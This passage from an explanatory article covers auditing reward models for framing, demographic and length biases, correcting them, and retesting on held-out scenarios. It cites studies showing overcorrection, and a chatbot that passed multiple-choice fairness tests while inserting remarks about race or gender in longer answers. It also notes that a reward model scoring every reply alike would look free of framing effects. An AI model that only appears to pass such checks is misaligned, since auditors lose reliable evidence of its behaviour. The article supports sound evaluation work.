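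A more complicated method did better. It took the replies the model had written for each version, scored both sets under the same prompt, and penalised any difference between their average scores. LLM judges rated the resulting model highest for treating the two versions alike. But with every method, the model still became more biased during reinforcement learning, only more slowly.

Even a perfectly invariant reward model would leave the chatbot with whatever shift its starting model had.

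Averaging also erases distinctions that some people endorse. Suppose a developer treats "open the sluice and flood the west village" and "leave the sluice closed and let the west village flood" as two wordings of one choice. The averaged margin then can't capture the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it, even if people still hold that view after reflection.

Demir and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by sorting their 2,582 pairs before training. In 1,737 pairs, both versions called for the same answer. In 379, the difference mattered, as when a user asks for notable female or male filmmakers. In the other 466, it was acceptable to answer the two versions either alike or differently. When they trained on all three groups but applied their corrections only to the first, the model still used the demographic information where it was relevant. They admit that the sorting involves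 contestable value judgements. A developer could sort moral dilemmas in the same way, placing the disease wordings in the first group and contested pairs of acts and omissions in the third.

### Repeating the test after a correction

After correcting a model, the auditor should repeat the full test on scenarios that nobody used to build or tune the correction. If the framing effect falls from 1.4 to 0.1 on the tuning scenarios but only to 0.9 on new ones, the correction has mostly fitted the tuning examples. If the effect on new scenarios is −0.5, the correction has gone too far, and framing now shifts the model's scores in the opposite direction.

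Developers have already overcorrected reward models for length. They noticed that older models favoured long answers and curated their training data to remove the preference. Fein and colleagues tested the result by pairing correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, then expanding the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. DeBERTa chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was long. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct solution was long, with AllenAI's falling from 81.2% to 56.2%. Removing a length direction raised that model's accuracy on long solutions to 75.5%. Testing the newer models only for a preference for long answers would have missed the problem. Moral judgements can be overcorrected too. In OMIT, step-by-step prompts turned part of the chatbots' omission bias into action bias.

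The repeat test should cover effects the correction did not target, since removing a position effect might change the lean towards "no". It should also include dilemmas with obvious answers and pairs that differ in an important fact, because a model that gives every reply the same score would show no framing effect but would fail on these items. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that vision-language reward models could be accurate on average and still change their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. They could also be consistent but systematically wrong. An auditor should therefore report accuracy and consistency separately.

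Before comparing the results with the first audit's, she should recalculate the multiplier that converts the model's margins to the human scale. A correction that halves every margin also halves the framing effect, from 1.4 to 0.7, without making the model's preferences any more consistent.

If the developer has trained a chatbot with the corrected reward model, the auditor should also test its free-text answers. One of Demir and colleagues' methods trained a chatbot to assign similar probabilities to each next word under both versions of a prompt. The chatbot did well on multiple-choice and yes-no tests, but in longer answers it inserted short remarks about the person's race or gender, and its replies to the two versions diverged.
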